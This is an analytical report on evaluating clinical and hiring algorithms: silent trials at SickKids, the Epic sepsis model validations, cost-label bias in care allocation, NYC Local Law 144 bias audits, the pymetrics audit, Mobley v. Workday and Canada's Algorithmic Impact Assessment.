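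Outside researchers can run experiments like this, but only the companies hold the full logs. In October, OpenAI published percentages without the underlying conversations. Two of the Claude study's four authors were from outside Anthropic and helped supervise it, but an Anthropic researcher did all the analysis. Public collections of chatbot conversations exist, but Tamkin and colleagues found that people in them used chatbots differently from how people use Claude. WildChat contained many requests for image-generator prompts, and another collection had more attempts to test a model's limits. Rates of emotional dependence in such collections might therefore be a poor guide to the rates in ordinary use.

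Sharma and colleagues published their classification instructions, so other companies could apply them to their own logs and report comparable totals. Outside researchers could also write instructions for a company to run, without reading anyone's conversations themselves. Journalists did much the same with Amsterdam's welfare data.

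## Hospital prediction tools before and after adoption

Unlike a chatbot's provider, a hospital often learns what later happened to the people its tools assessed. Assessors can therefore compare a medical tool's predictions with diagnoses, operations and deaths. Researchers in Toronto did this with a kidney model before any doctor saw its predictions. In the United States, other researchers used patient records to examine a sepsis alarm and a score for allocating extra care, both already in wide use. In all three cases, the records partly reflected what doctors had decided or what care patients could get, which affected both the tools and the assessments.

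### The silent trial at SickKids

Hydronephrosis is a swelling of one or both kidneys when urine does not drain properly. Some infants recover without treatment, while others have an obstruction that needs surgery. To tell them apart, doctors repeat ultrasound scans every three to six months for several years. They may also order tests that involve radiation and a catheter. Researchers at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto trained a neural network to predict from ultrasound images which children would need surgery, hoping to spare the others some of these tests.

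*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of the model on new patients. From August to December 2020, the clinical team treated children as usual without seeing the model's predictions, which a separate team recorded.

The main measure was the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to one who does not. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

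| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the development scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, original model | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, with age and side of the body added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, with the image format also corrected | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, retrained model | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

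In the first silent trial, the original model flagged every scan. Its sensitivity was therefore 100%, but that figure alone would be misleading because the model also flagged every unobstructed kidney.

The team suspected three causes: the new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side (42%, compared with 36%), and the images looked different. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney made almost no difference. The team then noticed that the development images were JPEGs, while many of the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEG before running the model raised the AUROC to 0.85 with age and side included, and to 0.84 without them. The file format therefore accounted for nearly all of the performance the team recovered.

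The original test could not have revealed this fault, because its scans came from the same collection as the training scans and had the same format. Someone might have noticed the difference earlier by comparing the development files with the hospital's current ones.

The team found the repair by experimenting on scans from the first silent trial, so the 0.85 may overstate the model's performance. The second silent trial is better evidence because it used 711 new scans from 202 children. Its error rates work out to about 73 correct flags and 293 false ones, or about one correct flag in five. Kwong and colleagues had set the threshold to catch at least 90% of obstructions because they considered missed cases particularly harmful. Whether the model would reduce invasive testing depends on how doctors respond to so many false alarms.

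The model was trained to predict whether a child would eventually have surgery. Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on families' preferences, surgeons' judgement and changing guidelines. If surgeons at SickKids operate too readily, a model that predicts their decisions perfectly will recommend too many operations, and those recommendations will score as correct in a silent trial at the same hospital.

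### Fairness, users and workflow in silent trials

Kwong and colleagues at SickKids checked the retrained model's errors by sex, side of the body, ultrasound machine and postal area. They report sensitivity above 90% in every group for which they could calculate it. But only six of the obstructed scans came from girls. The model identified all six, which is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as about 54%, and some of the scans may show the same child. The team also reports specificity above 50% in all groups, although it was 48% in their results for children with swelling on the left side only. They did not compare patients by race or income.

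The team also asked families about the tool. Of the 44 who answered, 34 said that knowing whether their child would need surgery mattered most, which is what the model predicts. About two-thirds supported using AI in their child's care. Others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor, or felt they knew too little about it. The questionnaire had not been validated and the sample was small, but the answers gave the team concerns to address before asking families to join a clinical trial. To assess workflow, the team timed how long a new user needed to get a prediction, and it took less than a minute.

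For *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases and found only 18 suitable studies of clinical AI after its development. They name four that used a silent trial, a shadow run or another kind of staged introduction, which is too few to estimate how many silent trials examine fairness, users or workflow. They also describe the methods of this phase as variable and not yet standardised. A recent silent trial at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, shows the more technical side of such work. For six months, a model predicted how long 1,052 heart patients would stay, and the hospital stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, the team then compared the predictions with the actual stays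 and calculated measures such as accuracy and sensitivity month by month.

Silent trials cannot answer some questions about users. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* explains that silent testing can show whether the necessary data arrive in time and whether a tool would raise too many alerts to be practical. Researchers have to show clinicians the output to learn whether it changes their behaviour or helps patients. *High Time for Pathology AI* adds that a silent trial cannot directly establish that a tool reduces workload. Copenhagen's cardiac-arrest software, for example, looked more useful before dispatchers saw its alerts on live calls than it did afterwards.

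### Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients treated early are more likely to survive. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. By 2021, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

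That year, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they called the first independent validation of the model. They compared its scores with the hospital's records of about 38,500 hospitalisations, so they did not need to see inside it. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* gives the main results as an AUROC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The model therefore missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and about seven of every eight alarms were false. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes the AUROC as far below the advertised performance.

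Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Much of the disagreement was over how to define sepsis. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes alone. A billing code may show that the hospital charged for treating sepsis, but not when the sepsis began. An early warning is useful only before sepsis begins, so the hospital's definition was closer to what its doctors needed. The researchers also complained in their paper that proprietary models had produced "an underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents".

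A later Michigan study found a more basic problem. The model used information such as antibiotic orders, which doctors place when they already suspect an infection. A score that rises after such an order may look accurate without giving the doctor any new information. When the researchers used only data recorded before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment, the model did no better than chance, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

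These results come from one hospital, and the model did better at some others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside validations. A customer could not tell from Epic's or Michigan's figures where in that range its own hospital would fall.

### The second version of the sepsis model

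Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on records of 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems.

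This time the developer's and hospitals' results largely agreed. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version at three sites, and the hospitals measured 0.82 to 0.92. However, Wong and colleagues cite an online meeting with two Epic staff as the source for Epic's figures, so readers cannot check how Epic calculated them. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same hospitals. The new version still performed fairly well when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90.

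The table shows how much the new version's performance varied between sites. The researchers chose each site's alert threshold so that the model would catch 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score (0 to 100) that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of analysed visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
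| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of these cases, possibly far fewer. A high AUROC also does not guarantee reliable alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts was correct than in Oregon because sepsis was so rare at MetroHealth.

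The last row covers patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before the hospital had their blood count results. The researchers excluded these patients because Epic advises against relying on the model at that stage. They made up almost a third of sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model caught 60% of the other cases and gave no usable warning for these, it caught only about 42% of all cases.

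False alarms also remained common. Staff would have to respond to about 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. A hospital can mute repeated alerts for the same patient, but this does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

The timing of the assessment makes the two versions harder to compare. Hospitals were already showing staff the new version's alerts, while the old version ran silently. A new alert might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, both of which the study's definition of sepsis required. The alert could therefore have helped a patient meet the definition and then been counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but note that sepsis rates stayed at their earlier levels after the change, which makes a large effect less likely. Running both versions silently would have been better, but the hospitals depended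 on the alerts for patient care. Testing the new version before the switch would have avoided this problem.

The same definition limits what the study can show about fairness. The researchers found no group, by age, sex, race or ethnicity, for which the model performed disproportionately badly. But a patient whose doctors never recognised the infection, and so never ordered cultures and antibiotics, does not count as a sepsis case. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the records will not show their mistakes or the model's. The study also did not measure whether the new version reduced deaths.

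In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the first Michigan study and three years after Epic released a replacement.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Health systems also use prediction tools to decide which patients should receive extra help with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one such commercial tool, typical of an industry whose products affected millions of patients. They compared its risk scores with signs of illness in patients' records and found that, at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients.

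The tool was trained to predict the cost of a patient's care. Cost is a convenient measure of need because health systems record it for billing and sick people tend to cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. A model can therefore predict spending correctly and still underestimate how much help Black patients need.

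In an invented example, two patients each have four chronic illnesses. The white patient sees specialists regularly, and care costs $2,000 per illness. The Black patient struggles to get appointments, and care costs $1,250 per illness. The health system offers extra help to anyone with a predicted cost of at least $7,500.

| | White patient | Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic illnesses | 4 | 4 |
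| Actual cost next year | $8,000 | $5,000 |
| Predicted cost | $8,000 | $5,000 |
| Extra help if the label is cost (cut-off $7,500) | Yes | No |
| Extra help if the label is number of illnesses (cut-off 4) | Yes | Yes |

The model predicts both patients' costs perfectly, but only one patient gets help. The Black patient would need six illnesses to reach the cut-off. Auditors who compared predicted with actual costs for each race would find no error. They would find the fault only by comparing the score with a measure of health.

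Changing the label to the number of illnesses gives both patients the same score. In the real data, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A model retrained on a new label might not reach that figure, because it would make errors of its own.

Other labels can also understate the needs of people with poor access to care. A count of diagnosed illnesses leaves out undiagnosed ones, and blood test results exist only for patients who were tested. Developers would therefore have to compare several labels. Cost may still be the right label for forecasting a health system's budget, but it becomes a problem when staff treat the forecast as a ranking of who needs help.

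### Whether the developers could have found the flaw earlier

Obermeyer's team studied a tool already in use, but the fault lay in a decision the developers made before training. A reviewer at the design stage could have asked whether the health system spent the same amount on equally sick patients of different races. A reviewer can answer that question without a model, given past records that show each patient's race, cost of care and severity of illness by some measure other than spending.

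The developer may not have had the records needed for this comparison. A developer that works only with insurance claims will have costs and diagnoses but may lack race and laboratory results. It would then need a hospital to supply the missing records, or to run the comparison and return totals, as Amsterdam did for the journalists who examined its welfare model. Even without a hospital's help, a reviewer could have predicted the direction of the bias, though not its size, from existing knowledge about unequal access to care.

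To estimate how many patients would lose out, assessors would also need the model's scores and the cut-off for extra help. They could obtain both in a silent trial, before the tool affected anyone. But the trial would help only if they compared the scores with patients' health, because the tool would have passed a check against the following year's costs.

An auditor with scores and patient records could have found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. To explain the pattern and recommend a fix, the auditor would also have needed to know that the model predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that convenient proxies that seem to work well are an important source of bias in many other fields. Using surgery as a label, as SickKids did, or billing codes, as Epic did, carries a similar risk, although neither study shows that these labels disadvantaged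 a particular race.

### Which hospitals test their own tools

The differences between sites in the sepsis study are a strong reason to test a tool wherever it will be used. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) presents CANAIRI, an international collaboration that promotes such local testing. Surveys suggest that local testing is becoming more common in the United States. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 2,562 hospitals. Among those that used predictive models, the share that had evaluated all or most of them for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share that had done so for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% evaluated or monitored their models after introducing them.

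The hospitals reported these figures themselves, usually through their chief information officer, and the survey cannot show how thorough the tests were. A hospital may have repeated the Michigan study on its own patients or looked at only a few dozen cases. The share of hospitals that could not say who had developed their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8% in a year.

Testing is also uneven. A study led by Nong, a health policy researcher, found that 61% of hospitals had tested their models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins, members of larger health systems and those that had built their own models were more likely to test, according to Healthcare Dive. Rural hospitals, those serving deprived areas and critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, were less likely to. *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and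 bias, study says*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, lists possible reasons Nong's team gave for not testing, including cost, a lack of technical staff, no financial incentive and a belief that testing isn't required.

Hospitals outside larger systems are also less likely to use such tools at all. Huang and colleagues found that 40.1% of them did, compared with 87.9% of hospitals within systems. Fewer patients are therefore exposed to untested predictions, but patients at hospitals without the tools also miss out on any that work.

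Some hospitals have too few patients to test a tool properly, even with enough money and staff. Suppose a rural hospital treats 40 people for sepsis in a year and the model catches 24 of them, or 60%. The true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. If eight of the 40 belong to a minority group, the margin of error for that group is about 34 percentage points either way, so even a large bias could go unnoticed.

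Small hospitals could reduce this problem by pooling their results. In the sepsis study, each health system analysed its own records by a common method, and the researchers combined the results without sharing patient data. A group of rural hospitals could do the same, perhaps with a university or the developer paying for the analysis. They would still have to check for large differences between sites, since a tool can perform well on average across ten hospitals and still fail at one of them.

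Testing will also have to cover generative AI, which produces text or images. By 2025, more US hospitals had adopted it than predictive AI, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. A hospital can compare a sepsis score with what later happened to the patient, but someone has to read the medical record to find out what a language model's summary left out.

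## Hiring software audited while in use

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. The requirement comes from Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, which *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes as the first law anywhere to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law demands much less than proof that hiring software is not sexist or racist, which some early news reports said companies would have to provide. Researchers who worked with a vendor, and lawyers who sued one, have looked for evidence beyond what these audits cover.

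### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank or classify people for hiring or promotion, if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The employer must commission the audit from someone with no financial stake in the company or the result. Most employers lease these tools from vendors, but the law places no duty on the vendors, many of which are outside the city's jurisdiction. The audit must take place within the year before the tool is used, according to *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a set of slides from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, so an employer needs one before it first uses a tool and a new one every year after that.

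The auditor normally uses historical data, which are records of how the tool scored or selected real applicants, with their sex and race or ethnicity where known. Employers that use the same tool can pool their records. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, which the rules define only as data that are not historical.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules leave it to the auditor to determine what access to the tool they should have, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Wright and colleagues add that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data or the internal workings of its software. An auditor who receives only a table of past results has less than black-box access.

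The employer must then post a summary on its website showing the results for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, and the number of people left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses such a tool. Applicants may ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so a tool with poor results can stay in use.

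### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 60 of the men and 36 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 24%, so the impact ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8.

That result is exactly at the threshold of the four-fifths rule, a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it to. This is only a rule of thumb, so a ratio below 0.8 does not prove illegal discrimination, and a higher ratio does not rule it out.

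The ratio can be misleading in small samples. If a tool advances 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio is 0.7, but advancing one more woman would raise it to 0.8. The ratio can also make a large difference look small when most people pass. If a tool advances 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is 0.92, well above 0.8, although women are five times as likely to be rejected.

When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. But employers set their own cut-offs, which may be much higher. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the published ratio is 1. If the employer then interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those are men, it interviews 4% of the women and 16% of the men, a ratio of 0.25.

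### Ability, applicants and groups outside the audit

Like statistical parity in the Amsterdam case, the impact ratio does not measure who would have done the job well. A program that chose applicants at random would score close to 1 for every large group, so an employer could publish excellent ratios for software that rejects good applicants of every race and sex. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of AI that screens résumés, warns that fairness audits often assume the tool is competent.

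The ratio also covers only people who applied. If a job advertisement reaches mostly men, 900 men and 100 women might apply. A tool that advances 10% of each group has an impact ratio of 1, but 90 of the 100 people it advances are men.

Local Law 144 also doesn't require audits to report results by age or disability. Research cited in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that industry lobbying helped keep the law's focus on race and sex. Yet the first algorithmic hiring bias case that the EEOC settled concerned age. In 2023, iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 over its use of a system that automatically screened out older applicants.

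### Pooled, missing and invented data

Pooling data from several employers can hide discrimination by individual employers. In this invented example, two employers use the same tool with different settings, and each receives applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) | 0.50, for women |
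| Employer B | 400 (40%) | 500 (50%) | 0.80, for men |
| Both, pooled | 600 (30%) | 600 (30%) | 1.00 |

Both employers could publish the pooled result, and a woman applying to Employer A would see no sign of a problem. Gerchick and colleagues analysed all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that had posted it. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include results from the same analyses.

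Of the audit reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data; it was unclear which the rest used. Some of the test data had little connection with hiring. One audit used scores from a random-number generator, and another used data that produced the same selection rate for every group.

Missing information about applicants was a more common problem, affecting 83% of the audits. To show how much it could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest selection rates a group could have. If *n* members of the group are known to have applied, *s* of them were selected, and *x* applicants did not give their details, then:

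Lowest possible rate = *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*)

Highest possible rate = (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

A group's selection rate is lowest if everyone who gave no details belongs to the group and was rejected, and highest if they all belong to it and were selected. For example, suppose a tool selected 160 of 400 women (40%) and 50% of men, for a ratio of 0.8, and another 100 applicants did not state their sex. The women's true selection rate could be anywhere from 160 ÷ 500 = 32% to 260 ÷ 500 = 52%. If the men's rate stays at 50%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.04.

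Under these extreme assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would be 28%. The second assumption is more realistic, but it would be wrong too if people who expect discrimination are more reluctant to state their race, as they may be.

Auditors can also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids unreliable figures, but it often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results. Even so, 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. All of these came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together.

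Some auditors nevertheless drew confident conclusions. One declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Audit firms see problems with the law too. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability and the range of groups covered among the challenges they met while building a compliance tool for their firm, Eticas.

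### Employers who decide that no audit is due

Wright and colleagues tested how easily a job seeker could find these audits. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leaned towards professional jobs.

| | Employers | Audit reports found | Notices to applicants found |
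|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The study does not show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. Some employers might not use such a tool, might send their notices by email, or might have decided that their tool is not covered.

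Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether their hiring software needs an audit. Under the city's rules, a tool substantially assists a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software, and only the one that gives its score more weight than any other criterion would need an audit. Outsiders cannot see how an employer weighs the score, so they cannot tell whether a missing audit breaks the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call null compliance. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

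This freedom may also affect which results become public. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the collected reports were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell short of the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. It did not respond to the researchers, and may have taken the report down because it had stopped using the tool.

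An employer has a reason to hide a low ratio, because it could help the EEOC or a rejected applicant bring a case under federal law, which could cost far more than the city's fine of $500 to $1,500 a day. The later study counted an audit as low if any one of its many ratios was below 0.8, whereas Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios, so the larger share of low results in the later study does not show that employers became more candid.

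The law may still have changed what some employers do. One told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. As in Amsterdam, staff who may also be biased then make the decisions, and the law does not require an audit of human decisions.

### The Comptroller's review and enforcement in 2026

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team found 17 cases of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while DCWP had found one.

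According to a statement from the Comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Wright and colleagues had described the same problem. An agency that waits for complaints will rarely hear from applicants who don't know that software rejected them. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the review made 13 recommendations and that the city promised improvements. DCI sells bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.

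The department became more assertive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that in October Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws as part of the city's AI strategy. The department has also gained money, staff and a new research and analytics division. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

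More staff could help the city find employers who wrongly claim the law does not cover them. But better enforcement would not add age or disability to the audits, or show whether a tool can identify good applicants.

### The pymetrics audit

A vendor can give auditors much more than a table of results. In 2020, a team led by Christo Wilson at Northeastern University audited pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants with games based on neuroscience research. According to *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019), people who already did a job well played the games first. A model then learned the pattern in their results and scored applicants on how closely their own results matched it. Pymetrics trained a separate model for each client and tested its models for differences between groups with audit-AI, a program it had also released to the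 public.

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) describe what they call a cooperative audit in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. Pymetrics staff introduced the auditors to the system, helped them with the code and supplied the information they requested. This white-box access, with some outside-the-box access, let the auditors check the process that produced the models. They examined whether the company's code correctly applied the four-fifths rule to new models, whether demographic data could enter the models directly, and what safeguards existed against mistakes or manipulation by staff. An auditor working from one employer's hiring records could not have answered these questions.

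*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) quotes the auditors as "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed the audit", subject to stated qualifications and limitations. The most important limitation was the agreed scope, which covered whether pymetrics kept its promises about fairness but not whether its games measured anything that matters in a job. If a firm's best salespeople happen to take more risks in a game, the model will favour risk-takers, even if taking risks has nothing to do with selling. A correct fairness test would not reveal this. The audit also could not show how clients' recruiters would use the recommendations.

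The audit also raised doubts about its independence. Pymetrics paid for it, and four of the paper's eight authors, including chief executive Frida Polli, worked for the company. Wright and colleagues mention a related concern, that companies are more willing to share data with researchers when they expect favourable findings.

Wilson and colleagues maintain that the audit was independent, and argue that companies will volunteer for audits only if they are practical and constructive. Pymetrics took no part in the Northeastern team's verdict, although it could correct its system first. This is a reasonable defence of the verdict, because without the company's cooperation nobody outside it would have checked the code, but it justifies the audit's scope less well, since a company that must agree to the questions can exclude any it doesn't want answered.

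### Evidence from the Workday lawsuit

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence that it would not give to an auditor, through a process US courts call discovery. In the best-known case about hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man in his 40s, sued Workday in February 2023. More than 11,500 organisations use the company's software. Mobley alleges that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability, which makes the case broader than an audit under Local Law 144. Four other plaintiffs over 40 say they too applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday with almost no success, according to a 2025 order in the case from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

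Unlike Local Law 144, the case also addresses the vendor's liability. The court allowed the plaintiffs to argue that Workday acts as an agent of the employers whose applicants it screens, a theory the EEOC supported. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains that the court wanted to avoid a loophole that would leave nobody liable.

In May 2025, the court let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which people over 40 could join if Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. More than 15,000 have since joined. The court did not find that Workday had discriminated, and Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the plaintiffs had to meet only a lenient standard. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs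 asked in September 2026 to bring further claims on behalf of much larger groups.

Workday replied on 10 November 2026 with two filings, which Bot Mutiny summarises in *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It opposed the larger groups and asked the court to break up the age collective. Workday argues that employers make the decisions and choose which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age at all, because the data they obtained in discovery do not include applicants' ages. Even a court's power to demand records is of limited use if the records lack the relevant facts. The expert might be able to estimate ages from graduation dates on résumés, if the plaintiffs can get them.

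Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because people who join such a case have mostly been rejected, so their accounts will be similar whether or not the features raised the rejection rate. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced at the same employer before and after it switched a feature on. That would require employers' complete records, including those of applicants who succeeded.

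Judge Rita Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027, just over four years after Mobley sued. If the age collective breaks up, its members would have to pursue their claims separately, and few could afford the statistical analysis needed to show how software used by thousands of employers had treated them.

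## Canadian and European rules on when to assess

New York City requires an audit of a hiring tool only once the tool is ready for use. Rules in Canada's federal government and the European Union (EU) apply earlier, while a system is still being designed or developed. Both rely mainly on mandatory self-assessment by the organisation that builds or uses the system. The Canadian rules have covered new systems since April 2020, but the EU has postponed most of its corresponding duties until December 2027 or August 2028.

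### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that federal institutions use for decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether someone receives a benefit. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules also apply to software that only supports a decision. A Canadian department therefore cannot avoid the directive by giving a tool's score little weight, which is how an employer in New York can avoid an audit.

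Before a system goes into production, a Canadian federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, and publish the results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, advises departments to fill in the questionnaire twice. They do so first at the beginning of the design phase, when the answers show which safeguards the project will need, and again shortly before production, to check that the answers match the finished system. After that, the department must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

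The 2023 text of the directive requires the assessment before production, while the early round is only recommended, with a "should," in the tool's instructions. The directive also exempts systems in test environments. A department could therefore do a shadow run before publishing anything, but probably not a live pilot like Amsterdam's, which affected real applicants.

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, and each answer adds points:

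| Area | Examples of what the questions cover | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating; effects on disadvantaged groups | 10 | 22 |
| System | What it can do; who developed it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs; whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision it makes or supports | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income; whether they can be reversed | 20 | 52 |
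| Data | Use of personal information; security classification | 16 | 55 |
| Total | | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department is doing to reduce the risks. Consultations account for 10 of these points, and the other 67 are for measures such as checking the data, recording decisions, giving people a way to appeal and protecting their privacy.

### From a score to a set of duties

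The tool deducts 15% from the risk score only if the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum. The result, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, determines which of four impact levels the system receives. The table shows some of the duties that the directive's 2023 text attaches to each level.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
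| Expected impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A person must decide | A person must decide |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion |
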